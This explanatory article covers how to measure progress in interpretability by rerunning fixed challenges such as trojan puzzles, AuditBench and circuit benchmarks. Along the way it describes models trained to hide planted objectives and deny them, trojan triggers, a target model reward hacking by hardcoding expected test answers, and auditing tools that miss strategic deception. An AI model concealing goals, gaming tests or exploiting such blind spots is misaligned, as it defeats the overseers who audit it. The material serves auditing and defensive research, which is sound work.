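# Rerunning old benchmarks to measure progress in interpretability

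## Why progress in interpretability is hard to measure

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what happens inside neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which an automatic training process adjusts until the network does its job well. Nobody writes down the rules it ends up following, so an engineer can read every weight in a language model and still not know why it produced one word rather than another.

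Each layer of a neural network computes a list of numbers, called an activation, and passes it to the next layer. Activations hold a great deal of information about the network's computation, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) points out that people cannot understand them in raw form. Researchers have built tools to translate them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and researchers then label these features. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses one language model to turn an activation into text and another to rebuild the activation from that text.

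For years, Anthropic's interpretability team tried to explain fully how neural networks work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year the team has turned to work that could help AI safety now or within about 18 months, partly because newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. People who plan to rely on interpretability tools need to know whether this year's are better than last year's. One way to find out is to try the newer tools on an old challenge with a known answer.

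### A trojan, a secret and a sentence about Mary

A trojan is hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a network and that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that watches computer traffic for intruders. An attacker who tampers with its training data can make it pass any traffic that contains a secret pattern. Ordinary tests miss the trojan because they don't include the pattern. The investigator has to determine whether a network contains a trojan and, in harder versions of the challenge, what the trigger is. The report describes two main approaches. One is to look for statistical oddities in the weights without running the network. The other is to work backwards from the network to an input that sets off the trojan.

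With language models, researchers can plant something closer to a secret objective. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and then trained them not to admit it when asked. Networks like these are called model organisms. Researchers train them to have a known flaw so that they can test methods for finding it, much as biologists breed mice with a known disease. The network under investigation is the target model, and the person or AI agent investigating it is the auditor. In an auditing game, the auditor has to find the planted behaviour without being told what it is. The auditor in AuditBench is another language model, which chats with the target model, uses tools the researchers supply, and submits ten guesses. A separate language model then checks whether any guess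 matches the planted behaviour.

Some of those tools are black-box, meaning they use only the target model's inputs and outputs. For example, an auditor can write the first words of the target's reply and see how the target continues. White-box tools, such as SAEs and steering, read or change the model's internals. In steering, the auditor adds a chosen list of numbers to the model's activations to push it towards a trait such as greater honesty.

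Finding a circuit is different because usually nobody has planted one. A circuit is the subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a particular task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", and across 100,000 such sentences the model rated the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A simple rule is enough: find all the names so far, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues traced the rule to 26 attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text. To test the result, they replaced the output of everything outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated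 names, which erased the information about who was who. They then measured how well the circuit still did the task. A circuit's faithfulness is how closely it alone reproduces the whole network's behaviour on the task.

### The missing scoreboard

Much of AI research measures progress with benchmarks, fixed sets of problems with known answers. A program that labels photographs, for example, gets each one right or wrong, so a bad idea soon produces a low score. An explanation of a network usually has no known answer to be compared with. The AuditBench researchers can score a method's output against a ground truth, a known correct answer, because they put it there themselves. Nobody has one for GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues acknowledged gaps in their circuit, which failed the hardest of their own tests. They also found backup heads that took over the task only after the experimenters switched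 off the heads that normally did it, so testing the mechanism changed it. If a later method picks out a different set of heads, either that method or the 2022 answer may be wrong. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists as an open question whether explanations of this kind have an objective ground truth at all.

Planting trojans deliberately does not entirely remove the difficulty. Reese and colleagues report that networks often develop trojan-like weaknesses with no attacker involved, by learning shortcuts such as a link between cows and grassy backgrounds. A detector that flags such a network would be marked wrong if the answer key lists only deliberate trojans, even though it had found a real weakness.

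Where there is no ground truth, researchers use proxy measures. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged them by how accurately they reconstructed activations for a given number of active features. The scores improved, but the team conceded in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in late 2025, that it had not known what a smaller but still sizeable error meant for what an SAE could do. The team learned more from tasks with a definite outcome. For example, it had predicted that classifiers built on SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. SAEs did prove useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a hidden goal.

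A 2024 survey, *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, found that most studies devised their own evaluations and compared a method only with similar ones. Two years later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes much the same situation. Researchers compare SAEs on reconstruction, sparsity or feature quality, and circuit-finding methods on coverage, faithfulness or compute used, and there is no way to convert a result on one of these measures into a result on another.

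Researchers also choose their own examples, and an explanation that fits one example well can still be wrong. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata retracts a famous explanation of this kind. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah had found a car detector in an image-recognition network that seemed to spread into a group of unrelated dog detectors. They thought the network was storing the car there for later layers to retrieve. This one hand-picked case was influential for about six years and helped persuade much of the field that networks combine unrelated concepts when they run short of room. Cammarata now says that nothing in the network retrieves the combination. The car detector was also the only such circuit the two of them showed, and the only one Cammarata ever saw. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and its interpretation may also turn out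 to be wrong.

In an older study from outside AI, researchers ran standard neuroscience analyses on the 6502, a computer chip whose design is completely known. The results looked plausible but missed how the chip works. The same danger is easy to see with NLAs, which output fluent prose. Their training rewards accurate reconstruction of the activation but does not explicitly reward a true description of it, so fluency is weak evidence that the description is true. Partly for that reason, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with independent methods.

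### For and against benchmarks

Critics inside the field have complained for years about cherry-picked and toy results. If researchers choose their own test for each paper, they can pick one on which their technique looks good. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) adds that much of the work uses simplified tasks and small models, and that the lessons may not carry over to realistic settings. It cites AxBench, a benchmark on which plain prompting and further training often beat interpretability methods at steering language models, a result that researchers would have missed if they had compared interpretability methods only with each other.

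*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) grades four common families of methods on whether their explanations are falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict behaviour. None meets all three criteria. SAEs fail on reproducibility and get a "maybe" on the other two, while attention (reading an explanation off what a model attends to) fails on all three. Toy problems are a reasonable place to start because people can study them without large computers and use them to isolate one difficulty at a time, but results on them don't show whether a tool works on a large model.

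The best-known reply to the demand for numbers is Olah and Jermyn's *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024). It begins with Anscombe's quartet, four sets of data points that share the same mean, standard deviation and correlation but look nothing alike when plotted. Olah and Jermyn argue that any single number hides most of what is going on, and that researchers in a young field do not yet know which numbers to trust. Biologists had to see cells before anyone could count white blood cells. In a case from their own work, a variant way of training SAEs looked promising on summary statistics, but they inspected the features by eye and found that the statistics were misleading. They would rather trust a "signal of structure", a pattern too intricate to be noise or an artefact of the instrument, as in Hooke's drawings of cells. They admit that it is very easy to fool oneself this way too,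 and the car circuit, which Olah helped to find, now looks like a possible example.

Their objection is strong against scores used as proxies for understanding, such as reconstruction error. It is weaker when the auditor must name something that a person planted, such as a secret loyalty, because the auditor either finds it or doesn't. Google DeepMind makes a similar point about an earlier auditing game, in which researchers tried to extract a goal that colleagues had trained into a model. It says that such a task tests whether anyone can understand what is going on inside the model, which is the purpose of interpretability.

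However, it is hard to build a realistic network whose mechanism is known. Researchers cannot be sure what a network has learned through ordinary training, and if they force a known mechanism into it, the result may be unlike any network that people use. Methods can also become fitted to the test. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", and so scores perfectly on a benchmark full of them but misses strategic deception. For these reasons, a high score is harder to interpret than a low one. If a tool cannot help an auditor find a flaw that is certainly there, its users should know, and they are unlikely to find out through inspection by eye.

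### What a rerun is

A rerun applies a newer method to an older, fixed challenge and compares the result with that of earlier methods. Two figures in Cammarata's essay show why the challenge must stay fixed. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found that about 1.7% of a language model's neurons (its individual computing units) were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. In 2026, a preliminary audit of a newer model, Qwen3-32B, estimated that roughly 90% of the neuron responses it classified had one main job. Some of this difference may be real progress, but the network, the tools and the meaning of a pass all changed, so nobody can tell from the figures alone how much the tools improved. Measuring that would require running the 2026 tools on the 2023 network and marking the results by the 2023 rules.

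Suppose an old method found the trojan in three out of ten networks, and a new method finds it in eight of the same ten. The networks and the correct answers are the same, so the improvement may be due to the method. But something else may have changed, such as the auditor's skill. The test may also have been contaminated, meaning that the answer reached the method, the auditor or the developer before the test. Or someone may have altered the task between the two runs.

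A rerun applies a newer method to an old task and compares the result with the earlier one. For example, a researcher might try a newer circuit-finding method on the sentences and model that Wang and colleagues used, GPT-2 small, and compare the resulting circuit with theirs. A rerun is easy to confuse with a replication, which repeats the original method to see whether the result holds up. Repeating Wang and colleagues' analysis to look for the same 26 heads would be a replication. A new benchmark sets a new task, so it can rank existing tools against one another, as AuditBench did when it appeared, but it has no earlier score to beat. It can be used for reruns later, when people try tools on it that its makers did not have. The mechanistic interpretability challenges of 2023 and MIB, a benchmark that includes circuit recovery, can now be used this way.

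## Choosing an old challenge that can be rerun

The choices made by an old challenge's makers limit what a rerun can show. If they deleted the networks, or set a task that the first tool solved completely, there is little left to compare. Six things are worth checking before using any computing time: a known answer, surviving models and data, an earlier method whose code still runs, a known score for guessing, room to improve on the best past score, and enough items to detect a difference.

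### What to check

A challenge needs a marking rule as well as a known answer, because a correct answer can take an unexpected form. The original networks also need to be available, along with the recipe for training them. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) rebuilt four of AuditBench's hidden behaviours by following its training recipe. This is a sensible way to get target models for a new experiment, but a score on rebuilt models isn't directly comparable with a score on the originals, because differences in training can change how easily a tool finds the behaviour.

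The earlier method's code matters because a published score may depend on the settings used. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, a program that tries removing a network's connections one by one and keeps those whose removal changes the output by more than a set threshold. On two small test networks, ACDC did badly when it replaced the removed signals with signals from a different input, but recovered the whole circuit when it replaced them with zeros. Someone who copied the worse score into a new paper would be comparing their method with a badly configured version of ACDC.

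The score for guessing is easy to calculate on a multiple-choice test. Stephen Casper's *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* (2023) describes a test with 12 trojans in which people look at pictures produced by a tool and pick the trigger from eight options. Guessing scores 12.5% and the best tool had reached 49%, which left plenty of room for improvement. For circuits, researchers often score how well a method ranks the true connections above the others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

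Baselines are harder to set for free-form answers because an auditor that has read the literature can guess well. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, found that Claude Opus 4.1 could guess roughly how a published circuit keeps track of which object is in which box, without running any experiments. In such cases the baseline is the same auditor's score without the tool.

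People tend to underestimate how many items they need. In the earlier example, an old method finds the trojan in three of ten networks and a new one finds it in eight. If the eight include the original three, the methods differ on five networks, and the new one succeeds on all five. If two equally good methods differed on five networks, one or the other would succeed on all five one time in sixteen. So even a jump from 30% to 80% leaves some doubt that the new method is better.

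Testing on more networks can settle which of two methods is better. ACDC had looked about as good as another method, subnetwork probing, on a handful of tasks. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) compared the two on 16 networks, and ACDC did better by a margin that chance would produce about four times in 10,000.

### Where the known answer comes from

Planting a behaviour gives the clearest answer key, but a tool's results depend a great deal on how researchers plant it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small language models three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines when a conversation turned to military matters. They used seven training methods, tuned so that each version of a model showed its quirk about equally often, and then tried four white-box tools. The same tool often did well on one version and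 badly on another. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers included them in the data for an ordinary training stage, which is more realistic, than when they added them afterwards.

A rerun on planted behaviours is still fair, because both methods are tested on the same models. However, a tool that improves from 40% to 80% on models that are unusually easy to read may have gained much less on realistic ones. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes several measures of realism and finds that they correlate with how well auditors do. It does not show that realism causes the difference in auditors' performance, and it warns that developers could over-optimise for the measures.

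A planted answer is also only what the trainers intended, and the network may have learned something else. One way to avoid this problem is to build the network without training it. *Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs into transformers (the type of network behind language models), so the circuit is known exactly. But Gupta and colleagues point out that most of the weights and activations in these transformers are zero, which makes them quite unlike trained networks. InterpBench therefore consists of small networks trained to follow a given circuit. These are more realistic, but their gradients, which measure how a small change inside the network would alter its output, are very small. This may handicap methods that rely on gradients, so a method's rank on InterpBench could partly reflect whether it uses them.

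More than one circuit may correctly explain the same behaviour. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One task was XOR, where the output is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many different circuits reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. A method may therefore lose marks for returning a correct circuit that isn't in the answer key. InterpBench reduces this risk because its training penalises a network whenever parts outside the intended circuit affect the output.

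Circuits that people have found in ordinary networks avoid the artificiality, but people can miss parts of them. The name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small achieves 87% of the whole network's performance. Wang and colleagues then searched for groups of heads to remove from both the circuit and the network, and for some groups the gap between their scores grew to 87% of the network's original score. A cruder circuit without the backup heads matched the whole network at least as well as the full circuit. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* used the name-completion circuit as an answer key, but acknowledges that such keys probably include unnecessary connections and leave out important ones.

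The labels people give to components can also be wrong. Earlier researchers had described an attention head in another model as attending to the previous token (roughly, the previous word). When Haklay and colleagues rechecked it, the head attended most to that token in only 42% of cases.

The result can also depend on how researchers compare two circuits. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) picked the ten highest-scoring heads from each of two networks. The two lists overlapped heavily when they broke ties by a fixed rule, and much less when they broke ties at random. Anyone rerunning a circuit challenge should therefore use the original's comparison rule, including its method for breaking ties.

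Researchers can also get an answer key by running a model many times and recording what it does. In one example from *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemma-3-27B explained a short animation script and misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30. The tool being tested is meant to help an auditor predict whether such an edit will change the model's behaviour. An edit counts as changing the behaviour if the rate moves by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moves by at most 15.

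This kind of test uses no planted behaviour, so it avoids the problems of artificial training. But it establishes only what the model does. Karvonen and colleagues do not treat their own explanations as ground truth, because many are probably incomplete or partly wrong. They use language models to filter out edits that change several things at once and behaviour that is unstable, such as when a trivial rewording changes the name of a story's heroine from Sarah to Anna. They also allow tools only to read the target model's internals, since an auditor who could change the prompt would run the experiment directly.

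### Two puzzles from 2023

In February 2023 Casper published two trained networks and challenged others to work out the secret rule used to label each one's training data. Casper wanted to see how interpretability researchers would do on problems chosen by someone else.

The image network sorted handwritten digits into two classes. Casper had taken one image, a handwritten 1, and measured how far every other image was from it by adding up the pixel-by-pixel differences. Images that were very close or very far went into class 1, and those in between went into class 0.

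Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the challenge in *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges* (2023). They plotted the activations of a late 200-neuron layer in two dimensions, and the points formed a V, with class 0 at the corner and class 1 along the arms. They then generated the image that most activated each neuron. In their account, 48 neurons detect the shape of a 1, 31 detect its negative (the same image with black and white swapped), and the other 121 do nothing. Casper had published the secret image as a hint. It landed at the far end of one arm, and its negative matched the other arm.

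Their rule takes each pixel *x* of a new image, multiplies it by *c* − ½, where *c* is the matching pixel of the secret image, and adds up the results. If the total falls in a middle band, the rule assigns the image to class 0. The rule agreed with the network on 96.2% of images. It differs from Casper's formula, but the two are nearly equivalent, so a marker who insisted on Casper's formula would have rejected a correct answer. If *c* is either 0 or 1, then |*x* − *c*| = *c* − 2*x*(*c* − ½), so for a purely black-and-white secret image, Casper's distance is a constant minus twice their total.

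They tested the explanation with causal scrubbing, replacing each neuron's activation with its activation on a different image that, according to the explanation, should have much the same effect. Between 93% and 94% of the network's labels stayed the same.

The transformer took two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and output 0 or 1. Casper's hidden program combined curved boundaries, a straight one and a repeating pattern. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explained how the network works but did not recover the program. They fixed its attention, which controls how much it draws on each input number, at the average value, and 92.9% of its answers stayed the same. They then found two directions in the activations that act as filters, and the network mostly outputs 1 when a pair of numbers passes both. They concluded that the network had largely memorised its training examples and filled in the gaps, so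 it had not learned Casper's program. Each puzzle took the two of them about 24 working hours, plus a few days for Heimersheim to do further tests and write up the results.

Casper called the image network a clear win for interpretability and declared the transformer solved "with an asterisk". Casper saw the transformer as evidence against the hope that networks learn tidy programs that researchers can read out, and noted that nobody had explained why its mistakes cluster near the curved boundaries. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did not see the lack of such a program as a loss, because they had found out what the network was doing. They have a good point. The puzzle was flawed because it asked researchers to explain the network, but its answer key described the training labels.

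A third researcher explained the same transformer quite differently. *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*, written after Casper published the program, argues that the network does have a coherent algorithm. The first number selects a pattern of 0s and 1s, and the second gives a position in that pattern. The sum of four of the 1,024 neurons in one layer reproduces 98.7% of the network's answers. Attention also seems to matter more than Heimersheim and Hobbhahn thought. Letting two of the eight attention heads vary normally raised agreement with the original network from 92.9% to 98.9%.

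The writer is not certain of this explanation either, and remarks that interpretability has "no solution manual". If it is right and the earlier explanation is wrong, causal scrubbing missed the error, because the earlier explanation had passed with about 94%. Casper found both solutions impressive.

### After the solution is published

As Casper wanted, outsiders took on problems they had not chosen, and the field learned something from both puzzles. But the puzzles are a poor way to measure progress since then, because the answers are on the web, where people and language models can read them. Even in 2023, one person found the image network's rule without studying its internals, by playing with the model and using a hint that Casper regretted giving.

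The image network has also already been solved, so a newer method could only solve it again, perhaps faster, and 24 hours of work by two experienced researchers is an imprecise baseline for comparing speed. Because each puzzle has only one network, a single success could also be due as much to luck or skill as to the method.

Researchers can avoid published answers by using new puzzles. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* offers a new small network most months. But to measure progress with these puzzles, researchers would have to run the older methods on each new one as well. Casper's test with 12 trojans is easier to reuse because it gives each tool a percentage score that researchers can compare with earlier results. A competition based on it ended in March 2024, and MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* lists four successful entries, one of which set a new record.

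| Challenge | Known answer | Models and earlier code | Score for guessing | Room left | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casper's image network | Labelling rule | Public | None set | None | 1 network |
| Casper's transformer | Labelling rule, which the network may not have learned | Public | None set | Unclear, with two rival explanations | 1 network |
| Casper's image trojans | Planted | Public | 12.5% | Yes, though a 2024 entry beat the earlier 49% | 12 trojans |
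| TrojAI | Planted, but similar weaknesses also arise by accident | Networks public, code varies by team | 50% if half the networks have trojans | Varies by round | Many networks per round |
| Hidden-objective game | Planted | Original model private, public copies exist | Auditor's score without the tool | Little, since human teams found the objective | 1 objective |
| AuditBench | Planted | Public | Auditor's score without the tool | Varies with the training method | 56 models, 14 behaviours |
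| GPT-2 small name circuit | Found by people, incomplete | Public | 0.5 on the ranking score | Unclear, since a perfect match would copy human errors | 1 circuit |
| InterpBench | Circuit trained into each network | Public | 0.5 on the ranking score | Varies by network | 86 networks |
| MIB, circuit tasks | Mostly none, scored on faithfulness | Public | Score of a random circuit | Varies by task | 4 tasks |
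| Prompt edits (Karvonen and colleagues) | Measured by sampling | Public | Auditor's score from the transcript alone | Yes, no tool tested has improved on that score | Thousands of behaviours before filtering |

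## Separating the method's contribution from everything else that improved

A rerun keeps the target models and the ground truth fixed, but almost everything else can change. In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on an auditing game that AI agents had played a year earlier. They used a newer auditor, ran it in different software, and revised the grader. They warned that their results were "not directly comparable" with the earlier ones.

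### What else changes

Only improvements to the interpretability method count as progress in interpretability, but other things commonly differ too between an old result and a new one: the AI auditor, the agent software that connects the auditor to the target model, the compute or token budget, access to the target's training data, the number of guesses, and the grader.

The agent software can matter a great deal. One of AuditBench's black-box tools gives the target model raw text to continue, with no chat around it. Auditors with this tool succeeded about 35% of the time, no better than auditors who could only chat. Sheshadri and colleagues then kept the same underlying technique but had a second language model write up to 100 varied texts at a time for the target to continue, and success rose to 58%.

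Some of that rise may be due to the budget. The auditor could write 25,000 tokens, but its tools' output didn't count, so a tool that returned 100 responses per call gave it much more evidence for the same official budget. *How to train your model organism* counts each white-box reading as two of the auditor's turns, and the choice between these rules could easily change whether a tool looks good. Researchers can also use more compute by pooling runs, which is how the agents in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* went from 13% to 42% in 2025.

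Extra guesses give an auditor more chances to be right. If each guess had an independent 5% chance of being right, an auditor would succeed 5% of the time with one guess and about 40% of the time with ten. Real guesses overlap, so the gain is usually smaller.

Background material in the auditor's instructions can change the result. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri, a program in which one language model audits another, to look for reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task). They gave the auditor an open-source codebase, which earlier research had found to make such audits more realistic. With the same models, the reward hacking score, on a scale from 1 to 10, fell from 4.8 to 1.3 for one pair of auditor and target and from 3.9 to 1.8 for another.

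More access to training data doesn't always help. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents did better when they could search only the earliest stage of the training data, which contained the answer, than when they could search all of it. With everything available, the agents mostly looked in the later stages.

The same researchers concluded that the earlier grader gave too little credit to reports whose evidence came from the model's internals, and added a clause to fix this. Two of them graded 22 reports by hand, adjusted the grader until it agreed with them, and froze it before grading all the runs. This is good practice, but the new clause raises the scores of the kind of tool they were testing. To compare old and new scores, someone would have to regrade the old reports with the new grader.

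### Old and new tools with old and new auditors

The basic design tests both tools with both auditors and keeps everything else the same. The success rates in this example are invented:

| | Old auditor | New auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Old tool | 10% | 30% |
| New tool | 16% | 40% |

Most of the gain from 10% to 40% comes from the new auditor, which adds 20 percentage points with the old tool and 24 with the new one. The new tool adds only 6 points with the old auditor and 10 with the new one. A paper that compared only the old result with the new one would report just the combined gain of 30 points.

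If the two improvements simply added up, the new tool and new auditor together would score 10 + 6 + 20 = 36%. They score 40%. Statisticians call the extra 4 points an interaction. The tool adds 6 points for the old auditor and 10 for the new one, so there isn't a single correct figure for its contribution. The average, 8 points, matches neither auditor's gain. The 10-point gain is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to use the tool today, since they will presumably use today's auditor.

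An interaction can also depend on whether researchers measure the gain in percentage points or relative terms. The new tool raises the old auditor's success rate from 10% to 16% and the new auditor's from 30% to 40%. It helps the new auditor more in percentage points (10 versus 6), but the old auditor more in relative terms (60% versus 33%). Researchers should therefore publish all four success rates, so that readers can do either calculation.

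A tool's contribution could shrink as auditors improve, because a strong auditor might discover by chatting what a weak one could find only with the tool. But it could also grow, because a weak auditor may not know how to use a good tool. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. Their agents never used plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. In one case, the target model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected test answers. SAE features pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. A better auditor might have discovered the cheating from the same features.

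Sometimes researchers can't fill in the whole table. The company that made the old auditor may have withdrawn it, and people who played an earlier auditing game can't play it again because they know the answer. Researchers can still run both tools with the new auditor to get the 10-point comparison, but they can't say how much of the 30-point gain came from the auditor.

The agent software, budget, data access, number of guesses and grader should be the same in all four cells. Testing every combination of old and new versions of these five, the method and the auditor would take 128 cells, which would be too expensive. If the old auditor runs only in its old software, researchers can change the two together, as long as they say that the "auditor" effect includes the software.

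The 30-point gain is still the right figure for someone who wants to know how much audits have improved overall, whatever the reason.

### Comparing the tools with no tool and with good prompting

The table only compares the two tools, so it can't show whether either is worth using. To find that out, researchers need a no-tool arm, in which the same auditor works with the same budget but can only chat. A tool's uplift is the success rate with the tool minus the success rate in this arm. If the new auditor in the invented example scores 35% with no tool, the new tool's uplift is 5 points and the old tool's is minus 5.

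Tools sometimes make auditors worse. In AuditBench, steering the target model towards honesty cut the auditor's success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%, partly because the steered models generated confessions to faults they didn't have, which gave the auditor false leads. A newer tool could raise the success rate ten points above honesty steering and still leave the auditor less successful than with no tool.

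The comparison also needs a strong black-box arm, because an auditor that can only chat with the model may be prompting it poorly. One AuditBench model, for example, is quietly hostile to AI regulation. The auditor identified this in 1 of 16 runs with no tool and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. With either of two black-box tools that tried many prompts automatically, it succeeded in 15 of 16, so the SAE was not the best choice for catching this behaviour.

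A white-box tool might still add something to good prompting, so the two are worth testing together. *How to train your model organism* argues that white-box tools should always be tested alongside the target's ordinary responses, since an auditor with access to activations could almost certainly prompt the model too.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes a similar problem outside auditing. Researchers had compared classifiers built on SAE features with classifiers built on ordinary activations. The SAE classifiers lost some of their apparent advantage when the researchers added stronger activation classifiers, which combined activations from across the text.

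A finding of no uplift may also mean that the auditor used the tool badly. After three white-box tools failed to help Claude Opus 4.8 predict the effects of prompt edits, Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, varied the number of tool calls, and rewrote the instructions by hand. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool. None of these changes produced any uplift, so poor use of the tools is a much less likely explanation.

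### Giving the old method today's tuning

The old tool also has to be as good as people can make it now. Metric learning, another branch of machine learning, shows what can happen otherwise. It trains networks to place similar images close together, such as photographs of the same bird species. By 2020, many papers were reporting that their new method had more than doubled the accuracy of a classic method from 2006.

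*A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) retested 14 methods on three image datasets. Every method used the same network and image processing, and got 50 rounds of automated search for good settings, followed by ten training runs with the best ones.

Most of the progress disappeared. On the bird photographs, the nearest image was of the right species 59.7% of the time with the 2006 method and 60.2% with the best newer one, from 2019, a difference within the margin of error. When Musgrave and colleagues combined the outputs of four networks trained with the same method, the 2006 method came first on this measure, with 68.1%. There was some real improvement on photographs of cars, where the best newer method scored 74.7% and the 2006 one 69.8%.

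The illusion of progress had several causes. Some newer papers started from a better network. Before any metric learning, one popular network scored 41.1% on the bird images and another scored 48.7%, and a widely cited 2017 paper used the better one while competing papers used the worse. Many of the low scores for older methods seem to have come from a single 2016 paper, which used only a tiny fraction of the information in each batch of images and set one important threshold to 1 when the best value is usually about 0.1. Later papers copied those scores instead of running the old methods properly. Most papers also chose their settings using results on the test images.

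Something similar happened with optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network's weights during training. Researchers had claimed that new optimisers were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the standard one, AdamW. Wen, Hall and Ma (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tuned every optimiser carefully and found that for models with 1.2 billion weights the fastest was only 1.1 times as fast as AdamW. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) warns that reusing AdamW's settings can also be unfair to a newer optimiser, because they may not suit it.

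In an interpretability rerun, equal tuning means that each tool gets the same number of attempts at choosing its layer, prompts, filters and so on, and the same help from the agent software. If the new tool in AuditBench had come with a model to write its prompts and the old one had not, the prompt-writing alone could have produced a difference of up to 23 points.

The tuning should use target models that don't count towards the final score. Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on 12 of their 56 models, but their published averages cover all 56. This is fair when comparing their own tools with each other, but someone who tuned a new tool on other models would be at a slight disadvantage when comparing it with the published averages.

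It is still worth running the old method once with its original settings before testing anything new. If the result is far from the published score, something in the set-up has changed. Improvements to the old method should not include the main idea of the new method, because the comparison would then no longer test that idea.

### How many runs are enough

AI auditors behave differently each time, so a single run says little. Suppose one tool succeeds in 3% of runs and another in 13%. Researchers usually want a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none, counting errors in both directions, and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size. The number of runs needed in each arm is roughly

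n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% chance. For 3% and 13%, this gives 7.84 × 0.1422 ÷ 0.01, or about 112 runs. A common variant of the formula, which estimates the random variation by assuming that the two tools are equally good, gives 115.

AuditBench uses 16 runs per setting for each target model. With that many runs, a tool with a true success rate of 13% has about a one in nine chance of failing every time.

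Detecting smaller differences takes many more runs. In the invented example, it would take about 355 runs per arm to tell 30% from 40%, and about 490 to tell 10% from 16%. Detecting the 4-point interaction would take about 3,300 runs in each of the four cells. Most reruns can therefore measure how much a tool helps a given auditor, but can't detect whether it helps a better auditor slightly more.

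### Why many runs on one model are not many tests

These calculations assume that every run is an independent test, but runs on the same target model tend to go the same way. In AuditBench, the auditor with no tool identified a model's concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, and a habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64. Running an auditor 115 times on one target therefore gives a good estimate of its success rate on that model, but the model may happen to suit the tool.

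Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the noise due to the choice of questions from the noise due to randomness in a model's answers to each question. In a rerun, the target models correspond to the questions, and repeating the runs reduces only the second kind of noise. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. With K answers per question, the variance of the average score (the square of its standard error) is (1 + 2/K)/3 times the variance with one answer. Two answers per question cut it by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. By this formula, 16 runs per target achieve almost all the possible reduction, so further computing time is better used on more targets.

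Treating related items as independent can make a result look far more precise than it is. In one reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, the test was only about as precise as one with a ninth as many independent questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another 2026 study that found standard errors in typical language model evaluations to be 40% to 60% too small.

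For AuditBench, 16 runs on each of 56 models make 896 runs per tool. But there are only 14 hidden behaviours, each planted in four models, and a tool that finds a behaviour in one model may well find it in the others. It is safer to calculate each tool's success rate for each behaviour and then compare the tools behaviour by behaviour. This pairing also removes some noise, because both tools are tested on the same easy and hard cases. If the tools' scores varied equally across behaviours and had a correlation of 0.5, pairing would halve the variance of the difference between them.

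If a challenge has only one target model, more runs can't show whether the result holds for other models. Researchers should say that the result applies only to that model.

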